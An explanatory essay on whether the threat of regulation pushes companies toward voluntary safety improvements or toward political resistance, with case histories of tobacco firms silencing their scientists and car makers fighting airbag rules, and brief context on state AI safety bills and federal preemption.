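# When the threat of regulation makes companies fight instead of improving safety

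## How a company can answer a threat of regulation

When a legislature considers a bill to impose safety rules on an industry, companies usually have months or years before any rules bind them. They can use that time to improve safety voluntarily, hoping legislators will lose interest, or to fight the bill. Companies commonly do both. Researchers have studied this choice for decades, mostly in industries such as tobacco, cars, oil and chemicals. It has come up again since 2023 over state bills on artificial intelligence (AI) safety.

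A regulatory threat here means a real prospect that a government will impose binding rules on an industry that does not yet have them. Voluntary safety effort, which many writers call self-regulation, is anything a company does for safety beyond what the law requires. Political resistance is the money and action that companies put into stopping, weakening, delaying or overriding rules. How a threat affects the balance between effort and resistance matters to anyone deciding whether to push for a bill that may well fail. A failed bill still does some good if the threat alone makes companies more careful. But if the threat mainly makes them build a lobbying operation, a failed bill may leave things worse than before, because there are still no rules and the companies have learned how to defeat them.

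### Two expectations

The more hopeful expectation, that companies will fix a problem themselves to prevent a law (forestalling regulation), is old, and people in business have sometimes stated it openly. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) opens by quoting the technical director of the American association of home appliance makers: "the only way to avoid government regulation is to move faster than the government." It also cites six big Wall Street securities firms that agreed in 1995 to tighten their controls on derivatives sales to head off legal restrictions. People who want a law have to learn about the problem, find each other and press legislators, which takes time and money (the organising cost). If companies fix enough of the problem first, what remains may not be worth a campaign, and the companies end up doing less than the law would have required.

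The same reasoning helps internal safety advocates, the employees who argue for more safety effort or for accepting rules. Once regulation is threatened, they can tell their bosses that the company will pay either way and that paying early is cheaper, whereas before they had to appeal to conscience or reputation when asking for money.

Some of the best support for this comes from corporate privacy offices. In *Privacy in Europe*, Bamberger and Mulligan (2013) drew on more than sixty interviews with regulators, lawyers and the heads of privacy at large companies in North America and Europe. In the leading American firms, the privacy chiefs had become senior executives with access to the board. One had twenty full-time staff and could direct 300 more employees in the business units. The two researchers later told the law professor Daniel Solove that low-level managers without status or influence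 had handled privacy in the mid-1990s.

Congress had still passed no general privacy law, but the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had started going after privacy practices it considered unfair or deceptive. Forty-five states had made companies tell people when their data leaked, and reporters had taken an interest. Nobody could say exactly what would satisfy the regulator, which helped the privacy officers, because executives deferred to the one person who seemed to understand what was required. One officer recalled bosses who asked for a wonderful privacy programme and added, "you tell us what that means." In Germany, a statute had long required companies to have a data protection officer. It gave many of those officers some influence, but they reached their full influence only after publicity, penalties and data breaches put company reputations at risk, with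 no change in the statute.

Bamberger and Mulligan describe a similar case at Yahoo. In 2004 the company gave the Chinese government information about the journalist Shi Tao, who went to prison. Yahoo then faced public condemnation, lawsuits and a hearing in Congress. It gave its privacy staff more power and money, and several years later it was fighting the National Security Agency's demands for customer data in a secret court.

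This is real support, but it is limited in two ways. The researchers picked companies that experts had named as leaders, and did not expect the answers to hold for companies in general. The pressure also came from publicity and from an agency that already had its powers. A pending bill is a different sort of threat because the company still has a chance to stop it.

The threat of regulation can instead lead a company to fight the bill, since defeating it may cost far less than complying with it for the next twenty years. Money and senior managers' limited attention then go to lobbying, and safety work gets what is left. The threat can also make internal safety advocates a liability. Before the bill, a memo arguing that the product is dangerous was only a nuisance, but now the bill's supporters could read it aloud at a hearing. An employee who thinks the company could live with the bill now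 contradicts its lobbyists. Managers may stop inviting such employees to meetings without any bad intent.

Even in Maxwell and colleagues' model of forestalling, companies may choose to fight. If the public can organise too easily, doing enough voluntarily to head off demand for rules becomes too expensive, and companies may give up that effort and risk the political fight.

### Forms of political resistance

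Lyon, Delmas and colleagues (2018), in *CSR Needs CPR*, put American business spending on lobbying at roughly $2.6 billion a year, and they count at least nine channels through which companies influence politics. In fights over safety rules, the main forms of resistance are these:

- Direct lobbying: company staff or outside lobbyists press legislators and officials to drop, soften or postpone a bill.
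- Trade associations: an industry body makes the same case for all its members, so that none of them has to sign it.
- Lawsuits: a company or its association asks a court to strike down a rule, or at least to freeze it while the case runs.
- Election spending: money goes to helping candidates who oppose the rules or defeating those who back them, often through a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates.
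- Public campaigns: advertisements, friendly think tanks and front groups try to turn voters against the rules, sometimes by imitating a spontaneous citizens' movement ("astroturf lobbying").
- Federal preemption: companies ask the national government to override the state laws they dislike.

Much of this is hard to see from outside. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court held that the government may not restrict independent political spending by corporations. Donors can stay anonymous if they give to a "social welfare" organisation whose advertisements avoid phrases like "vote for". Lyon and colleagues report that companies that have faced a boycott shift from campaign contributions towards less visible methods, such as lobbying or donations by the chief executive.

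A company's public position can also differ from that of a trade association it supports. The chief executives of Dow Chemical and Corning signed an open letter urging the United States to stay in the Paris climate agreement while also supporting the Industrial Energy Consumers of America, a trade association that was pushing the administration to leave.

### State law, federal law and the two meanings of preemption

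Many of the American fights depend on federal preemption. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so a state law gives way where it conflicts with federal law. States, unlike the federal government, have a general power to govern for health, safety and welfare, which courts call the police power. A state can therefore pass a safety law without waiting for Congress, and states often go first when Congress is stuck.

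*Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer for members of Congress, describes how federal law can displace state law. In express preemption, a federal statute or regulation declares that it displaces state law. Otherwise, a court may infer preemption. It may find field preemption if federal rules are so thorough that they leave the states no room, as with nuclear safety. It may find conflict preemption if a company cannot obey both sets of rules, or if the state law stands in the way of what Congress was trying to do. In doubtful cases, courts have sometimes presumed that Congress did not mean to displace the states' police powers, but the Supreme Court has applied that presumption inconsistently.

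Congress also decides how much state law to displace. A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states demand more. A ceiling sets a maximum and voids stricter state rules. A savings clause protects listed categories of state law. A company that wants fewer rules will prefer a ceiling, because one win in Congress blocks stricter rules in all fifty states, including those that have not acted yet. There are also respectable arguments for a ceiling. Adkins and colleagues list uniform national rules and the expertise of federal agencies in its favor. They list the value of letting states experiment, states' closeness to voters, and the role of state courts in compensating injured people as arguments against it.

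A president has less power than Congress to override state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order seeking to replace those laws with a single national standard. The following month, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge them in court. But unlike a statute, the order does not invalidate any state law, as IA Magazine's *Trump Takes Aim at State Regulation of AI* pointed out, so the government still has to win its cases.

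Economists such as Maxwell and colleagues use "preemption" to mean forestalling regulation, which a company does by taking enough voluntary action that the demand for binding rules fades. This is close to the opposite of the legal meaning. A company that forestalls regulation does more for safety so that no law passes, whereas one that seeks federal preemption wants a law to pass and need not do anything for safety. Keeping the word for the legal sense avoids confusion.

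Companies that ask for a federal law are not always resisting regulation. DeShazo and Freeman's *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation*, which looks at climate policy, argues that state rules can lead environmentalists and industry to demand federal regulation at the same time, for different reasons. The resulting bills can combine new duties for companies with limits on state laws. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, a bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives in June 2026 would require large AI developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models. One safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Whether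 support for such a bill counts as resistance depends on what the states would otherwise have done.

### What would count as evidence

If a threat caused a response, the response should come after the threat. This is hard to check, because companies see bills coming and may move before anyone has drafted one. Records also tend to start too late. The Toxics Release Inventory, a US public register of chemical releases from factories, has data only from 1987. Releases then fell by between 38% and 51%, depending on the class of chemical. The register may deserve some credit, since it made polluters visible and so made it easier to organise against them. But there are no earlier figures to compare with, and Maxwell and colleagues concede that nobody can work out precisely how much of the fall was due to the register.

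Lobbying totals are also a poor guide to a company's position because, as Lyon and colleagues note, US disclosure rules make a company report how much it spent on an issue but not which side it took. On climate, companies with very high emissions per dollar of output tend to lobby, and so do companies with very low ones, presumably for different things. In 2007 a group of businesses and environmental organisations formed the US Climate Action Partnership to lobby for a mandatory cap on carbon emissions, and their proposals became the blueprint for a bill that passed the House in 2009. A researcher who read high spending as opposition would have wrongly counted those businesses as opponents of the cap. Finding out which side a company took requires reading letters, testimony and proposed amendments, as well as the positions of the trade associations it pays for.

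Safety effort is just as easy to mismeasure. Pledges and published policies take little effort. The American car makers' Vehicle Recycling Partnership, one of Maxwell and colleagues' examples, amounted to standards for labelling plastic parts, while Germany had a programme for taking whole cars apart and reusing them. Results, such as injuries or tonnes of chemical released, are a better measure. The influence of internal safety advocates should also be judged by results. A senior title and access to the board are some evidence of influence, but disputes with the sales department that only one side could win are better evidence.

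Some of the improvement that follows a voluntary programme may have happened without it. In February 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched a voluntary programme to cut releases of seventeen toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. It offered companies good publicity and a little technical help, with no penalty for staying out. Releases of the seventeen chemicals fell 42% between 1991 and 1994, but releases of the other chemicals in the register fell 22% over the same years, so about half the drop would probably have happened without the programme.

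Fear of regulation does not explain all of the remaining gap of twenty percentage points either. Maxwell and colleagues suggest that the programme may have signalled a greater threat of federal rules for those seventeen chemicals, but the publicity and technical help may also have contributed, and the EPA may have chosen chemicals that were easier to cut. Lyon notes in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* that companies may also clean up voluntarily to save money, since pollution can be a symptom of wasteful production. On the other hand, the gap could understate the effect of the threat, because the register publicised every chemical on it and may have raised the threat for the comparison group too.

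### Companies that do both

Many companies lobby against rules and improve safety at the same time. This combination can have quite different explanations, so it proves neither that the threat of regulation worked nor that the improvements are a sham.

A company can use its voluntary efforts to argue against stricter demands. According to Maxwell and colleagues, at least one member of the American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, Union Carbide, used the programme as a reason to refuse stricter environmental practices. The economists de Bettignies and Robinson describe another possibility, in which a company lobbies for bad rules and then profits from being a "good citizen" under them, because it can capture part of the value that socially responsible employees create by fixing the resulting problems. In their analysis, the public may end up better or worse off, depending on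 the cost of political influence.

Honest effort to improve safety can also make a company fight regulation harder. Once it has made the cheap improvements, the next ones cost more, so it has a stronger reason to oppose a law that would require them. Growth alone can increase both safety work and lobbying, since a company that doubles in size will probably hire more safety staff and more lobbyists in the same year, even if no one has proposed a bill.

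## Tobacco companies and their own scientists, 1953 to 2009

The American cigarette industry is the usual example of companies that fought regulation and silenced the employees who knew how dangerous the product was, and it deserves that reputation. But lawsuits worried the companies at least as much as regulation did, so the case is a less direct guide to how companies react to a pending safety bill than people often assume.

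### A promise to do research

In 1953 researchers reported that painting tar from cigarette smoke on the skin of mice caused cancer. The heads of the biggest cigarette companies met the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton at the Plaza Hotel in New York to plan a response, as TobaccoTactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* recounts. On 4 January 1954 the companies published a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers. *TIRC Announced* quotes court papers from a later Florida lawsuit that put the intended audience at 43 million Americans.

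The advertisement, which PBS reproduces, pledged money for research "into all phases of tobacco use and health". It also announced a Tobacco Industry Research Committee led by a scientist "of unimpeachable integrity", with an advisory board of scientists who had no stake in the cigarette business. No law required any of this, so it was formally a voluntary safety effort.

In practice Hill & Knowlton ran the committee, from offices one floor above it in the Empire State Building. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, the firm's head, John Hill, had persuaded the executives that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it, because research money could amplify the scientists who doubted the link between smoking and disease. Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body, wrote in a May 1972 memo to its president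 that for nearly twenty years the industry had defended itself in litigation, politics and public opinion by "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". SourceWatch reproduces the passage from a court opinion.

Fear of regulation was probably not the main reason for the 1954 promise. Congress was not close to acting, while the companies had frightened customers to reassure, and smokers began suing that year. Regulation became a bigger worry in the 1960s. In February 1966, weeks after the first compulsory warning labels came into force, Brown & Williamson's top lawyer, Addison Yeaman, wrote to the company's British parent about resisting Congress and the Federal Trade Commission together. The Justice Department later described the plan as attacking the studies, suppressing unfavourable information, and telling regulators that the industry was speeding up its voluntary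 research.

### Lawyers take charge of the science

A smoker who sues a tobacco company in an American court can demand its internal papers, and the smoker's lawyers will search them for proof that the company knew its product was dangerous. A company scientist who writes that cigarettes are addictive therefore gives those lawyers evidence. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* quotes an industry memo that called addiction a prosecuting lawyer's "most potent weapon". The companies' standard defence was that people smoked by free choice, which is hard to argue when the smoker is addicted.

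The fullest account of how the lawyers dealt with this comes from a civil racketeering case that the Justice Department brought in 1999. Judge Gladys Kessler (2006), in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, found that the companies had schemed to defraud smokers in most of the ways the government alleged. An appeals court unanimously upheld her finding of liability in May 2009, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group. Her opinion describes at length the joint research that executives and lawyers directed. The industry committee's scientific board reviewed ordinary grants, but "special projects" bypassed it. Lawyers helped choose those projects, partly to develop friendly expert witnesses, and had special accounts to pay for more studies.

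The industry also commissioned research to use in fights over regulation. In 1992 it expected the federal workplace safety agency to propose limits on smoking at work. Michael Ogden, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, then proposed a national survey of exposure to second-hand smoke so that the industry could use it against any smoke-free requirement, according to *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study*. In March 1994, while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was looking into cigarettes, Philip Morris's outside lawyers commissioned six toxicologists to review cigarette additives. *The Toxic Effects of Cigarette Additives. Philip Morris' Project Mix Reconsidered* reports that they found the ingredients "not hazardous under the conditions of use". In both cases the prospect of regulation led to more health research, which would have counted as an improvement if safety effort were measured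 by research budgets.

### What happened to the scientists

In 1970 R.J. Reynolds closed the Mouse House, its animal laboratory in Winston-Salem, and dismissed the staff. Scientists there had been studying how smoke damages the lungs. The company could have been reacting to regulation, lawsuits or both. Congress banned cigarette advertising from television and radio that spring, and smokers had been suing for sixteen years. The closure is therefore weak evidence for or against an effect of regulation.

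The record is much better for Victor DeNoble and Paul Mele at Philip Morris. The company hired DeNoble in April 1980 to set up a laboratory in Richmond, Virginia, and help find a nicotine substitute that would be just as rewarding to the brain but easier on the heart. In *Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D*, DeNoble told the racketeering court that rats would press a lever to get nicotine into their veins. A drug that blocks nicotine in the brain stopped them, while one that blocks it only in the rest of the body did not, so the rats were after the effect on the brain. Mele showed that rats also developed tolerance, needing higher doses over time for the same effect. The laboratory also identified a promising substitute.

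In late 1982 DeNoble briefed executives in New York. One of them, Ross Millhiser, asked why he should "risk a billion dollar industry on rats pressing a lever". Early the next year lawyers arrived in Richmond and spent about six months reviewing and copying the laboratory's files. DeNoble's managers told him that the industry was under threat of lawsuits. In July 1983 they made him withdraw a paper on the lever experiments that the journal *Psychopharmacology* had already accepted. They encouraged him to publish only one study, which found that rats behaved normally after they stopped receiving nicotine. This suggested that nicotine did not cause physical dependence.

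That November the company's president and a senior lawyer, Fred Newman, came to watch the rats. Newman asked whether a government agency would use the same test to demonstrate addiction. DeNoble replied that the National Institute on Drug Abuse would use exactly that procedure, and Newman said, "Dammit, you've made us into a pharmaceutical company!" The FDA regulates pharmaceutical companies, so the remark is the clearest sign in DeNoble's account that anyone was thinking about regulation. But when Philip Morris shut the laboratory in April 1984 and ordered him to kill the animals, he heard it was because the work was inconsistent with the industry's position in litigation.

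Philip Morris still valued DeNoble as a scientist. It promoted him in August 1983, a month after blocking the paper, and told him in January 1984 to expand. It had also considered moving some of the work to Switzerland or paying him to do it as an outside contractor, so it apparently still wanted the results, provided they came from somewhere else. After the laboratory closed, he could take a much lesser job, accept a cash settlement or stay on the payroll while he looked for work. When he and Mele presented their findings at conferences in 1986, a company lawyer threatened action over their confidentiality agreements, and they withdrew the lever paper a second time. Much of this rests on DeNoble's memory of events some twenty years earlier, though the laboratory's 1983 report and the lawyer's letters support parts of it.

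Commercial motives are easier to see in Jeffrey Wigand's case. Brown & Williamson made him head of research in January 1989 to develop a safer cigarette. That September he met scientists from its sister companies in Vancouver, and he later testified that everyone there agreed nicotine was addictive (Wigand 2007, *Testimony of Dr. Jeffrey Wigand Before the House Subcommittee on Workforce Protections*). A company lawyer who had not attended cut the minutes from twelve pages to two and a half, which Wigand attributes to fear of litigation. In January 1990 the parent company's lawyers told the scientists that a lawyer would review every report and note before it became a permanent record. The company moved the safer-cigarette work to England.

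Wigand's last dispute was over coumarin, a flavouring that Brown & Williamson put in pipe tobacco. In August 1992 he received a draft federal report that classed it as a carcinogen, and he urged his boss, Thomas Sandefur, to remove it. Wigand says Sandefur refused because removing it would hurt taste and sales. Brown & Williamson fired Wigand in March 1993. The company gave a different reason, that he had been "less than truthful" and abusive to colleagues, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firm Chief Lied, Scientist Says*, and its lawyer insisted the coumarin had been safe. The documents do not show which account of the firing is right.

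The coumarin case is some evidence in favour of regulation. Federal law made companies disclose additives in cigarettes but not in pipe tobacco. The industry took coumarin out of cigarettes between 1986 and 1988, but Brown & Williamson left it in pipe tobacco because, according to Wigand, nothing required the company to remove it. If he is right, a modest disclosure rule led companies to remove an additive from cigarettes that Wigand, a vice-president at Brown & Williamson, could not get removed from pipe tobacco.

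Forcing these people out did not stop them from sharing what they knew. DeNoble testified to Congress in April 1994 and gave the FDA an affidavit. In May, Wigand began secretly teaching the agency about cigarette design, entering its offices through unmarked doors.

### Stopping the towns

While the companies fought lawsuits, towns and counties were restricting smoking in workplaces and restaurants. The industry wanted state laws that barred them from passing stricter rules than the state's, a ceiling like the one that opponents of state AI laws later sought from Congress. *Compromise or Capitulation?* calls this kind of override a key tobacco industry strategy. It mattered a great deal at the time because the strictest rules were local. No state had a comprehensive smoke-free law even at the end of 2001, according to *The Impact of State Preemption of Local Smoking Restrictions*.

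Eighteen states barred stricter local rules for indoor workplaces at some point between 1999 and 2021, according to *State Preemption and Local Tobacco Control*. At least sixteen of them had the bar in 1999. Six states dropped it between 2005 and 2009, and eleven kept it for the whole period. Adding bars on local rules about sales to young people and shop licences brings the total to 33 states. These figures don't show how many of the laws resulted from industry lobbying.

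According to company documents that Wigand reviewed for the broadcaster CBS, Philip Morris had a cigarette by June 1976 that was less likely to start fires and matched Marlboro on taste and cost in a consumer test. The company shelved it. The industry later held off a federal fire standard, but states wrote their own, which no federal law barred them from doing.

### Philip Morris changes sides

In August 1996 the FDA issued a rule restricting the sale and advertising of cigarettes to young people, on the ground that nicotine is a drug and a cigarette is a device for delivering it. The companies sued. In March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that Congress had never given the FDA power over tobacco.

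*Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute* describes how Philip Morris was already preparing internally in 1999 to work with regulators while still fighting the FDA in court. The company also sought out the expert committee that was advising the agency on lower-risk tobacco products, and was pleased with the committee's report. In 1998 it had voluntarily set up a department to prevent youth smoking, which soon began paying for programmes to help young people quit. McDaniel, Lown and Malone (2017), in *It doesn't seem to make sense for a company that sells cigarettes*, traced both activities to regulatory concerns. This is the response that the hopeful expectation predicts, although the programmes tried to change smokers' behaviour and did not change the cigarette itself.

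The company then supported bills to give the FDA the authority that the court had denied it. One failed in the House in 2004, and Congress finally passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act in June 2009. The Act lets the FDA limit what is in tobacco and smoke, and requires companies to disclose ingredients and their own health research. It also bans words such as "light" and "mild" from the packaging. But the FDA may not eliminate nicotine, and the limits on flavourings exempt menthol, as *Smokers' reactions to FDA regulation of tobacco products* explains.

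The files of Philip Morris, the largest cigarette company, contain one explanation for why it wanted government regulation. *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* found that the company's bad reputation was hurting its share price, political influence and staff morale, and that it hoped regulation would make it look responsible and improve its position in lawsuits. According to company market research reported by UCSF (2005), 63% of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe cigarettes can be safe.

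*Compromise or Capitulation?* also objects that the Act overrides state product standards, except on fire safety, and gives companies grounds for years of lawsuits by making the FDA weigh factors such as technical feasibility and smuggling. Rival companies complained that limits on advertising would protect the market leader, because a smaller brand needs advertising to win customers from Marlboro.

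The explanation based on image and lawsuits has the best evidence, though the study behind it dates from 2005, before the final negotiations. The other explanations may also be true. It is less likely that Philip Morris simply gave in to a rule it could not stop, because it was still backing bills in 2004 and 2005, after the Supreme Court had freed it from FDA regulation. But it still faced the Justice Department's racketeering case, under way since 1999, and federal regulation would have given it a better argument to make to a judge or jury.

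## Car makers, crash safety and exhaust rules, 1956 to 1984

By the mid-1950s car makers knew roughly how to make crashes less deadly, whereas cigarettes are hard to make safe. Over the next thirty years, the American car companies sometimes sold safety features voluntarily, sometimes installed them because the law required it, and sometimes spent heavily to avoid installing them.

### Ford's safety package

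In September 1955 Ford launched its 1956 models with stronger door latches and a steering wheel that gave way slowly on impact, both standard and meant to protect people in a crash. Buyers could add both seat belts and padding for $25. Ronan (1979), in *Seat Belts*, a history written for the US Department of Transportation, reports that Ford spent a third of its $21.8 million advertising budget on promoting safety, which no car maker had done before.

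The threat of regulation was weak at the time. Doctors' groups had mostly asked the companies to act voluntarily, and a delegate to the American Medical Association did not propose federal standards until that November.

The package came out of work by Alex Haynes, Ford's chief safety engineer, who had started a crash research project in 1951. Ford compared 81 crashed cars with belts to 81 similar ones without, and found that belts reduced injuries by about 60%. Haynes won over Robert McNamara, the vice-president in charge of the Ford Division, who then had to persuade older executives who thought that any mention of accidents would hurt sales. One of his arguments was that the government would soon step in if the industry did nothing. So even a remote prospect of regulation was some help to a person arguing for safety inside a company. But McNamara was already powerful, and he also had a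 commercial reason, since Chevrolet had restyled its cars that year and Ford had hardly changed its own.

Howard Gandelot, the safety engineer at General Motors (GM), was evidently not an internal advocate for safety. He told a reporter that nobody knew whether seat belts were any good, and he chaired a trade association committee whose 1955 report called belts "not essential for safe driving". Ford and Chrysler refused to accept the report, and the association never released it.

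Chevrolet pulled ahead of Ford in late December, and in January 1956 Ford's top management ordered its publicists to play safety down. By late summer the advertisements no longer mentioned it. The industry concluded that "safety doesn't sell", but the sales figures do not support this. Ford's factory sales fell 25.5% in 1956, while the industry's fell 26.6%, and Ford's market share rose from 27.6% to 28.4%. One buyer in seven ordered seat belts and 45% ordered padding, by Ford's count, and its suppliers could not make belt buckles fast enough.

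Ronan concludes that safety does sell, which also overstates the evidence. Six in seven buyers went without belts, and Chevrolet's restyling makes it impossible to say whether the campaign gained or lost Ford any customers. The figures do show that selling safety didn't ruin the company.

Ralph Nader, the industry's best-known critic, later wrote that GM executives had pressed Ford to stop. Ronan repeats the story but relies on Nader for the details. Whether or not GM did so, Ford retreated just as doctors and legislators were beginning to call for rules, so the threat of regulation, still weak and distant, was not enough to keep the effort going.

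### General Motors and Ralph Nader

Ten years later the threat of regulation was more serious. A Senate subcommittee under Abraham Ribicoff was investigating traffic safety, with Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, as an unpaid consultant. In November 1965 Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, about car makers' resistance to safer designs. The book got little attention at first, according to the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* (2022).

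GM hired private detectives to follow Nader and investigate his personal life. In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, Nader said that they tailed him to a Senate office building, where the Senate police caught them. On 22 March 1966 GM's president, James Roche, appeared before the subcommittee. Time's *The Spies Who Were Caught Cold* reported that he admitted GM had investigated Nader, said he had not known about it, and apologised. GM called the inquiry routine. According to the journalist Greg Daugherty, it said it had wanted to find out whether Nader represented people suing over the Corvair, a GM car that his book criticised. The book became a best-seller, and later that year Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which let the government set safety standards for new cars.

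Nader thinks the spying "helped the legislation" by outraging members of Congress. He is not a neutral witness, but the timing supports him. A 1989 history of car safety, summarised by the federal document service NCJRS (1989), points to other causes as well. Death rates were rising in the early 1960s while the companies made good profits, and crash researchers had given campaigners a technical case. The history also calls the Act as much a failure of corporate strategy as a success for consumers. The four big car makers had little presence in Washington and little idea how to behave there. They fought this threat badly partly because they had never needed to fight one before, and by the 1970s they were much better at it.

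### The smog decree

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued GM, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls, according to the court's opinion on vLex. Time reported that the alleged delay in pollution controls went back as far as 1953.

Such an agreement would make it harder for engineers inside each company to argue for new devices. An engineer with a working device can normally warn managers that a rival may sell one first, but that warning won't persuade them if the rivals have all agreed to wait. The agreement would also help the companies resist new rules, because regulators hesitate to require equipment that no manufacturer has shown to work.

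After eight months of negotiation, the companies settled by accepting a consent decree (a court order agreed without a trial) and admitted nothing. The decree barred them from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators on safety and emission standards, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). In 1981 the Justice Department agreed to let the decree lapse, but the judge withdrew his approval because the two sides had not followed the required procedure.

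No one knows how much harm the alleged agreement did. The government itself had encouraged car makers to work together on pollution devices, so some of the cooperation was legitimate. In a later private lawsuit, *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, the plaintiffs conceded that they were not trying to prove any specific delay.

### Converters and airbags

The Clean Air Act of 1970 gave the companies less flexibility because Congress wrote the limits and the deadline into the law itself. Cars of the 1975 model year had to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel than 1970 models. The most likely way to meet these limits was the catalytic converter, a canister in the exhaust system in which metals such as platinum turn pollutants into less harmful gases.

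The companies told the Environmental Protection Agency that they could not meet the date. GM warned that having to put converters on every 1975 model might halt production. In 1973, after going to court, the companies won a one-year delay, but the agency set interim limits strict enough that most 1975 cars had converters anyway, and production did not halt. Congress put off the full limits until 1980 for unburnt fuel and 1981 for carbon monoxide.

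GM was divided, or at least inconsistent, because its president, Edward Cole, was an engineer who favoured the catalytic converter. From 1970 he pressed oil companies to sell unleaded petrol, since lead ruins the catalyst. The law probably made his case easier to make. But Cole ran the company, so his success is little evidence of how much influence more junior engineers had. Converters also let GM retune its engines to use less fuel, which customers wanted after oil prices jumped in 1973 and 1974.

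Requiring airbags proved much harder. The 1966 Act left the details to the agency that became the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which required seat belts in new cars from 1968. Few people wore them, so in 1969 the government proposed "passive restraints", which protect people without their having to do anything. In 1972 it ordered them for the front seats of all cars built after August 1975. Companies could use airbags or belts that closed around the passenger automatically.

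Cole supported airbags too. GM sold about 10,000 large cars with them in the 1974 to 1976 model years before dropping them. Cole retired in 1974, and according to the history that NCJRS summarises, GM joined the rest of the industry between 1974 and 1977 in trying to defeat the passive restraint rule. His retirement may have left airbags without a defender at GM, but the only evidence for this here is the timing.

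Other companies had been fighting all along. *The Case for Some Regulation* describes Lee Iacocca of Ford arguing against safety rules to President Nixon in person. The rule then let companies fit an "ignition interlock" instead of passive restraints in cars built between August 1973 and August 1975. The interlock kept a car from starting until the front-seat belts were fastened. Most companies chose it, and drivers hated it. In 1974 Congress banned any standard that required interlocks and gave itself a veto over future passive restraint rules. Unnamed congressional staff told Mother Jones (1977) that Ford had written the ban, which is plausible but unproven.

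The government suspended the passive restraint requirement in 1976, imposed a new one in 1977 and rescinded it in 1981. The Supreme Court counted about sixty rulemaking notices in its 1983 *State Farm* opinion, available on FindLaw. NHTSA had estimated in 1977 that passive restraints could prevent around 12,000 deaths a year, assuming 60% of new cars would have airbags. By 1981 the companies planned to use automatic belts in about 99% of cars. Most of these belts would be a kind that owners could unhook and leave unhooked, a feature NHTSA had allowed at a manufacturer's request. NHTSA concluded that the rule might achieve very little and dropped it.

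Insurance companies sued, and the Court ruled in their favour. All nine justices agreed that if detachable belts were useless, the agency should at least have considered requiring airbags. The Court called the industry's campaign against the airbag "the regulatory equivalent of war".

Between 1975 and 1980, Volkswagen sold about 350,000 Rabbits with automatic belts and its own interlock. People wore the belts in 84% of those cars, compared with 34% of Rabbits with ordinary belts. As Justice Rehnquist noted in a separate opinion, the buyers had chosen that equipment, so the result may not apply to drivers in general. The sales do suggest that car makers could sell passive restraints.

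Converters reached most cars by 1975, but airbags did not. How easily the companies could undo each rule explains this better than cost and feasibility, since both devices met fierce objections on those grounds. The companies could change the exhaust limits substantially only by going back to Congress, whereas every new transportation secretary could reopen the airbag rule, and three did. Economists later modelled the point at which companies can expect to do better by fighting than by improving, and a rule that keeps coming up for reconsideration should make fighting more attractive.

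Accounts of the airbag dispute name many chairmen and cabinet secretaries but hardly any engineers below the top ranks. *The Case for Some Regulation* mentions "a few dissidents" inside the industry who cared about safety, but there is little like the sworn testimony of the tobacco scientists. It is therefore unclear whether airbag engineers lost influence because of the fight.

### A rule with an escape clause

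After losing in the Supreme Court, the government had to decide again. Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole responded with NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard; Occupant Crash Protection* (1984), which required passive restraints in 10% of each company's new cars from September 1986, 25% the next year, 40% the year after, and all from September 1989. But the whole requirement would lapse if, by 1 April 1989, states with two thirds of the US population had passed laws that required people to wear seat belts and met certain conditions.

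NHTSA included the clause because it believed that well-enforced belt laws would save the most lives soonest, at almost no extra cost, since nearly every car already had belts. But the clause also let the companies avoid the requirement if enough state legislatures passed such laws, regardless of how the companies built their cars.

The car industry immediately began to push for seat-belt laws through Traffic Safety Now, an organisation it funded. A group of doctors had got the first law passed, in New York in 1984. After that, Traffic Safety Now was the main force behind the laws in nearly every state that passed one, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Overview of NHTSA Passenger Car Campaign*. Brian O'Neill, who ran the insurance industry's road safety institute, said that people had been trying to pass such laws for more than ten years and described "a snowball effect, once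 the money poured in". His remark was reported by the Associated Press and quoted by FEE, a free-market think tank. Nader, in *GM Seat Belt Drive Merely a Smoke Screen to Kill Air Bags*, pointed out that GM had itself opposed a seat-belt requirement in the late 1960s.

No reliable figure exists for the cost of the campaign. The National Motorists Association, which objects to belt laws, puts it at $100 million without giving a source. Even if that is right, it was a tenth of the roughly $1 billion that NHTSA had expected the passive restraint rule to cost in 1981, so lobbying was a good investment if it had a fair chance of working. The government estimated that airbags would add $320 to the price of a car, while the manufacturers said $800.

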